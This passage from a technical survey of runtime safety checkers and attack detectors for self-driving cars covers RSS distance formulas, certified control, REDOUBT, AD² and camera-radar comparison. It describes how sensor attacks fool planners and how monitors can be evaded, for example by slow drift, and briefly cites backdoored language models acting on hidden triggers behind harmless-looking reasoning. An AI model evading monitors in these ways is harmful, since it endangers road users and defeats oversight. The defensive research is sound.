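Traffic rules come last. *SafetyNet* rejects a trajectory that runs a red light or a stop sign or takes another driver's right of way. The racing version of the Supervisor checked only a few simple rules, such as a maximum speed. City rules sometimes conflict. For example, a car that may never cross a solid line will wait behind a broken-down van until the van is moved. Stahl and colleagues leave the ranking of rules to later research. The example car also has a sensor problem, because neither radar nor a laser scanner can detect the colour of a traffic light. Unless the checker gets its own camera, it can stop the planner from running a red light only if the planner has recognised that the light is red.

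Stahl and colleagues describe a planner that gives the Supervisor both an ordinary trajectory and an emergency trajectory that ends at a standstill. Both must pass the Supervisor's tests. If either fails, the car follows the emergency trajectory that passed in the previous cycle. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a driving system that verifies recovery manoeuvres before using them, has a weaker last resort. If no trajectory passes, it brakes, even though that braking has not passed the same test.

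### The following distance

All collision checks of this kind depend on a forecast, and the forecast for the van may be wrong. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduces a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which avoids forecasting by assuming a reasonable worst case. When the car is following the van, RSS assumes that the van may brake hard at any moment and that the car responds late and brakes only moderately.

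Let the car's speed be v and the van's u. For a response time ρ, the car may still be accelerating at up to a. In that time it covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches the speed v + aρ. It then brakes at b or harder, which takes at most another (v + aρ)²/(2b). The van brakes at no more than B and covers at least u²/(2B). The smallest safe gap is the difference between the two stopping distances:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

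or zero if this is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the van brakes harder than the car. Once the two have the same speed, the van is the slower one from then on and the gap shrinks until both stand still. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

In this example, the car and the van are both initially travelling at 15 m/s. The car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s². The van brakes at 8 m/s².

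- While responding, the car covers 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 m and reaches 16 m/s.
- While braking, it covers 16² / 8 = 32 m.
- The van covers 15² / 16 ≈ 14.06 m.

The smallest safe gap is 7.75 + 32 − 14.06 ≈ 25.7 m, so the actual gap of 30 m passes with 4.3 m to spare.

A checker should accept a trajectory with an unsafe gap if the car responds correctly to it. If another driver pulls in 15 m ahead, for example, the gap is unsafe whatever the planner does. The car may use its full response time, but it must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds this way never hits the vehicle in front, provided that vehicle does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. The rule sets a limit for each vehicle separately and then applies the strictest one, which keeps the computation small in dense traffic.

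### Strict and loose limits

The proof is only as good as the numbers that someone puts into it. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Smallest safe gap | Holding speed 30 m behind the van |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 25.7 m | Accepted |
| Own car brakes at 6 m/s² | 15.0 m | Accepted |
| Own car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 36.4 m | Rejected |
| Response takes 1 second | 38.1 m | Rejected |
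| Van can stop instantly | 39.8 m | Rejected |

A checker with the loosest of these settings would accept a gap of 15 m. If the van then brakes at 8 m/s² and the car manages only 4 m/s², the car hits it at about 9 m/s. With the strictest setting, the car assumes every vehicle ahead could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this extremely defensive and say it does not allow traffic to flow normally. It may not be safer in a city, where other drivers tend to pull into a 40 m gap and the car has to brake each time.

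Mobileye, which developed RSS, gives the example of a residential street lined with parked cars, where a child could ride out at any moment. The safest car would crawl along the street, but no human drives like that. Mobileye wants regulators to decide how much risk is reasonable and set the RSS parameters to match. That seems right for how hard other vehicles brake, which is an assumption about other drivers. The car's own braking can be measured, so a company should have to show that its cars achieve the assumed figure with worn tyres.

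Strict rules also raise false alarms. In one simulated race, another car overtook the supervised car and cut in, and the distances fell below the RSS limit twice. The first time, the supervised car was slightly ahead and the race rules made the driver behind responsible, so Stahl and colleagues counted the situation as safe. The second time, there was a real risk of a crash. They tested 32 critical scenarios and report correct verdicts, but they accepted any verdict during a fairly long interval before the last chance to brake, and they describe these intervals as generous. On recordings from the real racing car, which kept conservative distances, the Supervisor never intervened.

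### SafetyNet in San Francisco

*SafetyNet* reports an early test of a learned planner with a rule-based checker on public roads. Toyota's Woven Planet collected 380 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, trained the planner to imitate 300 of them and kept 80 for testing. When a plan failed the checks, a fallback layer generated alternatives that held the speed, kept a distance or stopped, and chose the acceptable one closest to the original plan.

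The 95% cut in collisions comes from simulation. The team replayed the test drives in 25-second scenes and let the planner depart from the recorded path. Other vehicles stayed on their recorded paths but could slow down to avoid the car. The team counted a collision whenever the car came within 5 cm of a road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer |
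|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Overly passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

With the layer on, collisions stayed close to zero even when the planner had learned from less than 50 hours of driving, so safety in these tests came mostly from the rules.

However, the scenes contained only what the car's perception system had detected during the original drive. If the system had missed a parked car, the simulation left it out too and could not register a collision with it.

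In road tests, the system drove more than 150 miles through downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. It merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked cars. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. This was workable for *SafetyNet* because the fallback plan was usually similar to the one it replaced, but a car that could only stop in its lane would make little progress. The tests were also too short to confirm the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, which would produce an average of only 0.7 collisions in 150 miles.

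In one of the failures that remained in simulation, the planner brought the car close to the dividing line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer had no rule about distance from the line and made too little allowance for wrong predictions.

### When planner and checker share a wrong distance

Suppose the true gap to the van is 22 m, but the perception system reports 30 m to both the planner and the checker. The planner holds its speed. The checker calculates a minimum safe gap of 25.7 m and accepts the trajectory because the reported gap is larger. It would have rejected the trajectory if it had received the true gap. If the van brakes at 8 m/s² and the car performs no better than the formula assumes, the car runs into the van at 5.4 m/s, or about 20 km/h.

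The checker's arithmetic is correct, and more tests of the trajectory would not help because they would all use the same 30 m. This reliance on perception data is the main weakness of the designs described so far. Stahl and colleagues state that the Supervisor needs correct perception data, which they assume the racing car gets by radio. Moller and colleagues' checker takes its list of objects from the driving software it supervises.

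Real crashes suggest this weakness matters. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined four fatal crashes for which investigators had published reports. In three, the automated system failed to detect a lorry, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. Even a flawless check of the trajectory against the system's own list of objects would probably not have prevented any of these crashes.

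Giving the checker its own perception is hard. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues argue that a checker should be verifiable (small enough to prove correct), honest (intervening only when necessary) and sound (preventing collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions). They argue that a conventional checker can't have all three properties, because being both honest and sound requires sophisticated perception, which makes the checker too complex to verify. Today's automatic emergency brakes often react too late to prevent the crash, so they are not sound. RSS with the car's full perception can be honest and sound but isn't verifiable. A learned checker such as *DriveVer* (2026), a network with 34 million parameters that scores and corrects trajectories, isn't verifiable either.

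### Certified control

Chow and colleagues propose that the planner submit a certificate with each action. The certificate contains sensor readings that support the action and a statement of what they are supposed to prove. The sensor signs the readings so that the planner cannot forge them. The checker then only has to judge the evidence that the planner has found. This works when evidence is hard to find but easy to check.

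This approach works well with a laser scanner because each reading is direct evidence that the straight line from the scanner to the point of reflection is empty. To drive ahead, the planner selects readings that cover the lane, and the checker tests whether they leave any gap wider than a set limit. In snow, the planner has to filter out reflections from the flakes, but the checker's test does not depend on the filtering method.

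The team tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow. The checker accepted certificates when the lane behind the confetti was clear. The team then made the planner wrongly filter out thin cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The missing readings left holes, so the checker rejected the certificate. The checker had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the part that built the certificates.

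This would catch the false distance of 30 m. Every laser beam aimed at the van comes back from 22 m, so the planner has no readings to prove the lane is clear beyond that. If the planner leaves those beams out, the certificate has a gap as wide as the van.

The method has limits that matter in city traffic. With one setting the team describes, the checker finds any obstacle wider than 3.5 cm at 3.7 m, but at 96 m the obstacle must be 90 cm wide, so the checker could miss a motorcycle. It also cannot tell a paper bag from a rock. The certificate contains distances but no speeds, so the checker treats the moving van as a stationary obstacle. Under the assumptions above, the car would need 39.8 m of clear road and could never follow the van at 30 m. Chow and colleagues suggest that certificates could include RSS rules, which would also require signed evidence of the van's speed.

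Evidence from cameras is weaker. In a second version, the planner submits an image with its proposed lane lines, and the checker tests whether the lines are parallel, properly spaced and visible in the image. The check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, almost two planning cycles. The checker also rejected good certificates when queuing cars hid the lines or the paint had faded.

A larger obstacle for the example car is that an end-to-end planner may have no evidence to give the checker. Chow and colleagues assume that designers can explain why their controller works, and they contrast this with end-to-end learning. A model like DrivoR has no laser data and no explicit statement that the lane is clear. Chow and colleagues also mention a variant that fits better, in which the checker has its own sensor and the certificate only specifies where to look. For a planned trajectory, that is the strip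 of road the car is about to cover.

### A separate sensor for the checker

*Perception Simplex* uses the same kind of geometric laser detection as Synergistic Redundancy. It avoids the dilemma of Chow and colleagues by offering a weaker guarantee, which depends on an obstacle's height and distance.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detection method on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and found that the method had missed none of them. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or out of place, and in 10 the method had split one vehicle into pieces. The result is encouraging, but the people who built the system also judged the doubtful cases, and none of the scenes had rain or fog.

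They also simulated a car approaching a vehicle in its lane about 2,400 times, deleting the vehicle from the main system's list of objects in some runs. Below a calculated speed limit of 17.7 m/s, the car in those runs did as well as one that braked from the first instant.

The safety layer adds little computing time. Its obstacle detection took 7 milliseconds on average and 38 at worst, compared with 69 and 129 for the main system. The extra hardware is a bigger burden, since someone has to buy, mount, calibrate and clean a second set of sensors. The limit of 17.7 m/s is optimistic, because it is based on braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of only 0.01 seconds. With the example car's firm braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of two planning cycles, the same formula gives 14.8 m/s. With the cautious figures from the following-distance example (4 m/s² and 0.5 seconds), it gives about 11 m/s, or 40 km/h.

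False detections also cause some extra braking. Like Synergistic Redundancy, the design does not override a main system that has detected an obstacle and drives into it anyway, because hitting a deer, for example, may be better than swerving into another car. The example car's checker should be stricter and reject any trajectory that leads into the van.

### Corrupted measurements

A separate sensor is of little use if an attacker can falsify its readings too. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) worked out how many falsified readings a safety switch can tolerate in a mobile phone network. A learned controller shares out the load between radio cells, and a monitor switches to a verified fallback when a cell nears overload. Many of the monitor's measurements come from phones, and an attacker can own some of those phones. Signatures don't solve this, because a signature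 proves where a reading came from, not that it is true.

The main result applies when an attacker can falsify q measurements and nobody knows which ones. A monitor that intervenes only when there is real danger can then guarantee safety if and only if removing any 2q measurements still leaves enough to determine whether there is danger.

The gap to the van illustrates the rule. If one sensor reports 22 m and another 30 m, and either could be false, no calculation can determine which is correct. With three sensors and only one false reading, the two correct readings agree. So q = 1 requires three independent measurements of the gap. The checker only needs to determine whether the gap is more or less than 25.7 m, not its exact length, and in some of Al-Eryani's networks this weaker requirement let the monitor tolerate more falsified measurements.

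With fewer sensors, the checker can still be safe if it assumes the smallest gap consistent with the measurements, but an attacker can then stop the car by faking an obstacle.

Adding a measurement that the attacker cannot reach helps far more than adding a doubtful one. In a simulated network of six cells with two trusted counters, the monitor could tolerate one false measurement. With a third trusted counter, it could tolerate false data from all six phone-based channels, because the three trusted counters were enough by themselves.

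Al-Eryani proved the rule for a linear model with noise-free measurements and a fixed set of corrupted channels, conditions much simpler than city traffic. The negative half should carry over to traffic more easily than the positive half because it also holds with noise. If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce identical measurements, better software cannot tell them apart.

For the example car, the checker should therefore compare 25.7 m with the smaller of the radar and laser distances. An attacker has to deceive both sensors to make the checker accept the 22 m gap, but a false echo in either one is enough to make the car brake.

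## Building a detector for attacks on the planner

A checker does little to prevent needless stops, whether a false echo or a deceived planner causes them, because a stationary car keeps its distance and breaks few traffic rules. The checker will also accept a trajectory that takes the car past its turn and along a legal street. The attack detector is meant partly for these cases, since it looks for manipulation whether or not the resulting trajectory is dangerous.

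*SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes a physical demonstration in which objects around a parked car disturbed the laser detections. The driving software needlessly braked hard to yield to the parked car.

A safety monitor can miss diversions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested faulty planners that reached required checkpoints late, took inefficient detours or skipped checkpoints while still driving safely. A monitor that predicted only whether the driving would stay safe detected none of these faults. Missions succeeded 48% of the time with this monitor and 44% with no monitor. An attacker who wants the car in the wrong place could aim for the same result, although these were faults rather than attacks.

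A detector can also help when an attack deceives the checker. Suppose someone feeds false echoes to both the radar and the laser scanner, so that the gap to the van appears to grow from 22 m to 30 m. The checker accepts the 30 m gap. But if the change happens within one planning cycle, a detector that compares successive measurements can raise an alarm, because the van would have to pull away at 80 m/s to open the gap by 8 m in that time.

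### Four kinds of signal

Detectors differ mainly in the signal they use. The table lists four signals and gives, for each, an attack it could reveal, an attack it would probably miss, and a harmless event that would produce the same signal.

| Signal | Could reveal | Would probably miss | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | An altered image unlike anything in the training data | A pattern that makes an occupied lane look like an ordinary empty one | A ladder lying in the road |
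| Uncertain output | Interference that leaves several trajectories with similar scores | An attack that gives a dangerous trajectory a high score | A junction where two manoeuvres are equally good |
| Disagreement between sensors or planners | A pattern that hides the van from the cameras but not from the radar | Matching false signals in both sensors, or a weakness that both planners share | Darkness, which affects a camera but not a laser scanner |
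| Mismatch between the model's stated reasoning and its trajectory | An attack that changes the trajectory but leaves the text alone | An attack that makes the text and the trajectory wrong in the same way | A loosely worded sentence |

Most of these entries are inferred from how the detectors work, not from experiments. Of the detectors described below, only AD², which inspects camera images, has been tested against attacks in published work.

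### REDOUBT

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines signals of unfamiliar input and uncertain output. It attaches to an existing learned planner without retraining it. The planner's encoder turns the scene (the car's own state, other road users, stationary objects and the map) into a list of numbers called the scene code. REDOUBT uses this code to estimate how familiar the scene is and how likely the planned trajectory is to go wrong.

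To measure familiarity, REDOUBT uses flow matching, a method for training generative models. During training, it pairs random points from a simple, known distribution with the codes of real training scenes. A network learns the velocity that carries each random point to its scene code. After training, following these velocities moves random points to places where the codes of ordinary scenes are common. To judge a new scene, REDOUBT runs the movement backwards, from the scene's code z to a starting point z₀, and computes

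log p(z) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ ∇·u dt

Here p₀ is the simple distribution, u is the velocity, and ∇·u is the rate at which the flow spreads neighbouring points apart. The integral corrects for this spreading. For example, if the flow stretches a cluster of points to twice its length in one direction, the integral is ln 2 and the density halves. A low p(z) means the training data contained few scenes like this one.

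REDOUBT then takes a weighted average of this value and the planner's confidence, which it calculates from the planner's scores for candidate trajectories. The average worked best with 50% to 80% of the weight on p(z). Adding the confidence clearly helped, but an attacker could manipulate it, since Bouzidi and colleagues showed that altered images can shift a planner's scores.

The estimate of whether a trajectory will go wrong needs dangerous examples for training, and these are scarce in recordings of good drivers. Wang and colleagues therefore label trajectories with a violation energy score. They cover the outline of the car with circles of radius R and measure the distance d from the centre of each circle to the nearest obstacle, at every point of the trajectory. The score is

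E = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ φ(dₜᵢ), with φ(d) = max(0, e^(R − d) − 1)

where T is the number of points in the trajectory, t counts the points and i counts the circles. A circle that keeps clear of every obstacle adds nothing. Suppose the example car's trajectory has 40 points, R is 1 m, and the front circle's centre comes within 0.5 m of the van at the last 10 points. Each of those points adds e^0.5 − 1 ≈ 0.65, so E = 10 × 0.65 / 40 ≈ 0.16. If the centre ended up 1 m inside the van, each point would add 6.4. For leaving the road, the penalty grows more gently, as max(0, R − d).

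Trajectories that score above a set limit are labeled as violations, and a network learns to predict these labels. In the car, the network estimates the probability of a collision and the probability of leaving the drivable area. It makes these estimates from the planner's encoding of the scene, without any measurement of the distance to the van.

The two estimates give four combinations, and REDOUBT treats only one of them as safe.

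| | Confident plan | Uncertain plan |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | Safe, for example driving straight across a junction | Unsafe, for example a left turn through dense traffic that ended in a collision |
| Unfamiliar scene | Unsafe, for example an overconfident turn across oncoming traffic | Unsafe, for example a drop-off area where the trajectory drifted off the drivable surface |

Testing only the input would accept the left turn through dense traffic, because the planner had trained on such turns, and testing only the output would accept the overconfident one.

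### How well REDOUBT separates the cases

Wang and colleagues tested REDOUBT with four learned planners (PlanTF, PLUTO, GameFormer and PlanScope) on nuPlan, which sorts its scenes into 73 types. They counted the more common half of the types, which contain 95% of the data, as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar, and trained the planners only on the familiar types. The table averages results over the four planners. The threshold for detecting unfamiliar scenes is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, and the threshold for detecting collisions and road departures is set to catch 95% of them.

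| Test | Unfamiliar scenes accepted as familiar | Cases flagged without an at-fault collision | Cases flagged without a road departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recordings | 55% | – | – |
| Closed loop, other traffic does not react | 60% | 63% | 54% |
| Closed loop, other traffic reacts | 61% | 58% | 53% |

REDOUBT thus missed more than half of the unfamiliar scenes. The best of the seven older methods in the comparison missed 73% to 74%, so REDOUBT is a real improvement, but it is still far from dependable as an alarm. The collision estimate is no more dependable, because to catch 19 out of 20 at-fault collisions, the car would have to treat well over half of its collision-free driving as suspicious.

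The paper also reports that the complete system catches 90.5% of potentially unsafe cases, compared with 55.3% and 65.7% for two simpler methods. It defines "unsafe" broadly, counting every unfamiliar scene even if the planner committed no violation. Unfamiliar scenes without a violation contribute 10.7 of the 90.5 percentage points, unfamiliar scenes with a violation contribute 78.6, and familiar scenes with a violation contribute only 1.2. The paper doesn't give a false alarm rate to go with the 90.5% figure. A detector that flagged everything would score 100%, and the results in the table suggest that REDOUBT's false alarm rate is high too.

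None of the test cases was an attack. The unfamiliar scenes were rare traffic situations, and the planners received correct positions for all objects. The 90.5% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of attacks that REDOUBT would catch, and it may well do badly on some of them. If a pattern on the van's doors removes the van from the scene code, what remains is the code of an empty street, which is a very familiar scene. The collision estimate would use the same code, so it would not predict a collision with the van. Poisoned training data is also a problem, because the poisoned examples are part of the data that defines what is familiar.

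REDOUBT is fast, though. It adds 3 to 11 milliseconds per plan, a small part of the example car's 100 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues suggest using its output as supplementary information for the car's other decision-making, which seems the right role given these figures.

### Whether the inside of the planner is the place to look

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) asked whether a planner's internal representation helps predict its errors. They studied VAD, an end-to-end planner, on 5,119 moments from nuScenes. They counted a moment as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's, or if the plan led to a collision that the human had avoided.

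The measure was AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. REDOUBT reaches 0.82 to 0.85 on a different task, telling unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones. Scores based on how unusual VAD's internal representation of the scene was had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.53, so they were almost useless for predicting failure. A network trained to recognise failures from VAD's internal planning representation reached 0.84. But a network that received only the car's own motion, the navigation command and the planned trajectory reached 0.90, and adding the internal planning representation did not improve it.

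This is convenient for an engineer because this kind of monitor can run on a separate computer without access to the planner's internals. But the monitors scored well mainly at predicting disagreement with a human driver. For plans that come within 1 m of another road user, which matter more here, both kinds of monitor scored only about 0.70. The tests also used recordings, so they don't show whether acting on the alarms would have prevented anything.

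Unfamiliarity can still be a useful signal elsewhere. On a second network, which draws lane maps from camera images, the best measure of unusual scenes reached 0.73. An engineer should therefore test such a detector on the actual planner before relying on it, and compare it with a simple monitor of the planner's inputs and outputs.

### AD² and altered camera images

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built a detector specifically for attacks on end-to-end models. They first measured the damage from three attacks in the CARLA simulator. The first blurs the images, as sound waves can by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The second adds faint traces of objects that are not there, and the third imitates electromagnetic interference, which leaves coloured stripes. The attackers had no access to the driving models, and all sensors except the cameras worked normally.

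Blurring every image cut the Transfuser model's driving score from 100 to 0.13. The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Blurring one image in eleven, or about two a second, cut it to 36. A second model, Interfuser, has a built-in safety controller and generally held up better against the other two attacks. Without any attack, though, it completed only 74% of the route before time ran out, because it drove slowly and made unnecessary stops. All runs used the same 1,130 m route, and some results are erratic. Severe interference in every image stopped Transfuser almost at once, but the same interference in every fourth image left it with a perfect score.

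The detector checks for inconsistencies between cameras and between consecutive time steps. It takes the current images from three cameras with overlapping views, along with the images from the previous time step, 0.05 seconds earlier. A small network compresses each image into 64 numbers. One transformer layer then compares the three cameras, and another compares the two time steps. The detector assigns the current images to one of four classes: clean, blurred, ghost objects or interference. It has 1.1 million parameters and takes 0.16 milliseconds per check on a graphics card.

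The detector made no mistakes on 4,450 test cases from a route it had not trained on. CyberDet, a detector with more than twenty times as many parameters, was right in 98.1% of cases. The perfect score deserves some caution because the training data contained the same three attacks as the test cases, from the same simulator. Sahu and colleagues did not test the detector on any other kind of attack.

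They tried two versions of an anomaly test, which looks for images that differ from clean ones and is not trained on any particular attack. The better version identified every blurred case, but it put 99% of the clean cases and all the ghost-object cases in the same class as the interference. The test failed on two of the three, and an engineer who cannot list the attacks in advance would have to rely on something like it.

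The attackers also did not know about the detector. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that an attack designed to evade it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which are hard to produce in a noisy environment. This argument is plausible for the blur and the interference, but it applies much less to ghost objects, because an attacker who can already alter the digital images does not have to produce a physical signal.

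On the example car, a detector like AD² could also easily miss a printed pattern on the van. The pattern is a real object, and every camera that has the van in view records the same pattern from one moment to the next, so there is no inconsistency to detect. Such a detector is better suited to attacks on the camera hardware or the image feed.

### Disagreement between sensors

A pattern that deceives cameras has no particular effect on a radar, so disagreement between the two is a promising sign of that attack. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, propose measuring it as

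e = |d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r)

where d_c and d_r are the distances from camera and radar, and σ_c and σ_r are their uncertainties. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) With invented numbers, suppose the camera puts the van at 30 m, give or take 3 m, and the radar puts it at 22 m, give or take 0.5 m. Then e = 8 / 3.5 ≈ 2.3, which is a clear disagreement. If the attack also makes the camera's estimate look very uncertain, say 15 m either way, e falls to about 0.5 and the disagreement seems to disappear. The opposite can happen too: Zhou and colleagues warn that a sensor under attack may report a wrong distance with high confidence.

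Disagreement also does not show which sensor is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from earlier moments and checking which sensor departs from the prediction. If the van was 22 m away a tenth of a second ago, the camera's estimate of 30 m does not fit. An attacker could evade this check by shifting the camera's estimate by 10 cm in each cycle, which adds up to 8 m in 8 seconds. Zhou and colleagues present the whole scheme as a direction for research and did not test it.

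The study did test how five existing systems that combine camera and radar data respond when one sensor is disturbed. Even moderate disturbances to the images seriously worsened the systems' performance, while disturbances to the radar data had much less effect. The systems relied mainly on the camera and often discarded radar readings that did not match it. A car that merges its sensor data this way discards evidence that a detector needs, so the engineer should compare the readings before combining them.

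Ordinary conditions also make sensors disagree. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which studies how mirrors mislead laser scanners, gives two examples. At night, a camera can miss a real obstacle that the laser scanner detects clearly, and a simple consistency check would then reject it as a phantom. A reflective road sign can be obvious to a camera but return few laser points. An attacker can also make the sensors agree on something false. Khan (2026) showed this in *Cross-Modal Phantom* by simulating matching false signals in camera and laser data.

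An end-to-end planner like DrivoR adds a practical difficulty because it never outputs a distance to the van. An engineer could train a small network to read vehicle positions from the planner's 64 scene vectors and compare them with the radar's. This would test what the planner itself has detected, although the planner may use its vectors differently from the added network. A separate camera network is easier to build, but it may detect a van that the planner misses. The camera network and radar would then agree, and the detector would raise no alarm.

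Comparing two planners does not require distances. If a second planner brakes while the main one holds its speed, something may be wrong with the main planner or its inputs. But this comparison has the same weaknesses as a vote on trajectories. On recordings, a method based on disagreement among predicted trajectories ranked plans by their error less accurately than REDOUBT did for all four planners.

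### SPARQ

Many disagreements don't matter. If the planner has missed a parked car on the far side of the road, stopping for it would be pointless. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents SPARQ, a network that judges whether a missed object makes the current plan dangerous.

SPARQ needs a separate monitor that reports roughly where a missed object is and how fast it is moving. SPARQ combines this report with the planner's view of the scene and the proposed trajectory, and rates the trajectory as safe, risky or safety-critical. To create training examples, the researchers deleted a vehicle from a recorded scene and had a planner produce a trajectory without it. They then put the vehicle back and scored the trajectory against a ranked list of rules, with avoiding collisions at the top.

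On recorded scenes from Las Vegas, Chakraborty and colleagues report a false positive rate of 8.1% and a false negative rate of 8.5%. SPARQ identified 92% of the safety-critical plans, and 72% of its warnings in that category were right. A more cautious method, which assumes the missed vehicle could go anywhere physically possible, identified 99%, but only 30% of its warnings were right. SPARQ can also rate about 256 alternative trajectories in 24 milliseconds and recommend a better one. In one example, it selected a trajectory that briefly left the road to avoid a car the planner had missed.

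These tests simulated failures of perception, not attacks, and the researchers gave SPARQ the position of the missing vehicle. A real monitor would sometimes report the wrong position or nothing. An attacker who can forge the monitor's reports could also make SPARQ reject good plans. For a van straight ahead, the example car's checker already tests the plan with simple arithmetic, and a network that is wrong about roughly one plan in twelve should not replace it. SPARQ would be more useful for missed objects beside the car's path, where the danger depends on what they do next.

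### Stated reasoning and the trajectory

Some recent driving models write a short explanation before each trajectory, such as "changing lanes because the traffic ahead is slow." A trajectory that doesn't match its explanation is a warning sign, and detecting it requires no second sensor. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this on Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA with 10 billion parameters.

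The dataset contained 150 explanations with their trajectories, collected from simulated drives and labelled by hand. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they described something that was not there, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match their trajectories.

Comparing a sentence with a list of coordinates is hard without knowing where the lane is. In one case, the model wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved to the right. Relative to the lane, the car did move left, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. The monitor that worked best therefore gives a language model the text, the trajectory and the car's position relative to the lane. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge,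 it found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms among the 74 matching pairs. Without the lane information, it found 18 and raised 15 false alarms.

Mismatches were associated with unsafe trajectories. Nine of the 100 trajectories were unsafe. Seven of those did not match their explanations, and the other two matched exactly. The monitor flagged all seven mismatched unsafe trajectories, but it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones.

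Speed is a problem for now. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a judge that writes out its reasoning, took 3.75 seconds per check, during which the example car travels 56 m. The fastest judge, Jev 1.14, took about 0.1 seconds but raised 22 false alarms among the 74 matching pairs. The researchers also removed the unreliable explanations by hand before testing the monitor, which can't be done in a moving car.

Yu and colleagues did not test any attacks, but they cite work in which language models with backdoors acted on a hidden trigger while writing harmless-looking reasoning. Comparing a driving model's text with its trajectory might expose this behavior. It would probably not expose a pattern that hides the van from the model, because the model could write that the lane is clear and hold its speed, and the text and trajectory would then agree.

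### Anomalies and attacks

All of these detectors respond to something unusual, inconsistent or uncertain, whether or not anyone intended it. REDOUBT treats a drop-off area as unusual because its training data contained no such scenes. A camera and a laser scanner disagree at night because the camera needs light. A careless description of a good manoeuvre counts as a mismatch. Such events are probably far more common on ordinary roads than attacks, so an alarm alone is weak evidence that someone has interfered with the car.

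The opposite error, accepting an attack as normal, is more dangerous. The object lists that Sadeghi and colleagues manipulated mostly looked unusually accurate, and the roadside objects that Wan and colleagues used to stop cars could have been there by chance. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has good reason to choose inputs that look normal, and a detector that has learned only what is normal does little to catch them.

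The car has to avoid the van whether the cause is a rare scene or a manipulated camera feed, but the cause affects what should happen afterwards. A rare scene calls for more training data, whereas a manipulated feed calls for taking the car out of service and warning the operators of similar cars. The detector should therefore record which signal caused each alarm, alongside the sensor recordings the car already keeps.

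The example car's planner writes no explanations, which rules out the comparison of reasoning and trajectory. A reasonable set of detectors would be:

- A comparison of the van's position in the planner's scene vectors with its position according to radar and laser. This is the best match for a pattern that hides the van from all four cameras.
- A test for inconsistent camera images, like AD², against tampering with the cameras or their feed.
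- A limit on how fast a measured distance, or the car's own reported position, may change between cycles. It is cheap, but slow and careful manipulation would pass.
- A comparison of the car's progress with its planned route, and a record of stops for which radar and laser show no obstacle. Many such stops are legitimate, for example at a red light.

The detectors can run on the second computer and need a copy of the camera images and scene vectors. The checker must not receive this data, so that a manipulated image can at worst cause an alarm and cannot make the checker accept a dangerous trajectory.

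## Setting the alarm threshold and handing over to the fallback

An alarm helps only if the car can respond to it sensibly, and that depends mostly on how many alarms are false. An attack detector usually produces a score in each planning cycle, and the engineer chooses the threshold at which the score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless scenes.

### False alarms at ten cycles a second

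A false alarm rate of 5% is too high for the example car. It runs its detector ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, so an hour of harmless driving would produce about 1,800 false alarms, or one every two seconds. To average only one false alarm in 100 hours, the car would need a rate of about 1 in 3.6 million cycles.

Dangerous situations are also rare, so most alarms are false even if the detector misses very little. Take a detector that catches 95% of collisions and flags 58% of safe cases, as REDOUBT did in one of the closed-loop tests by Wang and colleagues. Suppose that one case in 1,000 ends in a collision. In a million cases, the detector then flags

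- 950 of the 1,000 cases that end in a collision, and
- 579,420 of the 999,000 safe cases.

About 0.16% of alarms are correct (950 / (950 + 579,420)), or one in 610. This is optimistic because it assumes one collision in 1,000 cases, which would mean a crash about every four hours if a case were 15 seconds of driving. If crashes are rarer, the share of correct alarms falls almost in proportion.

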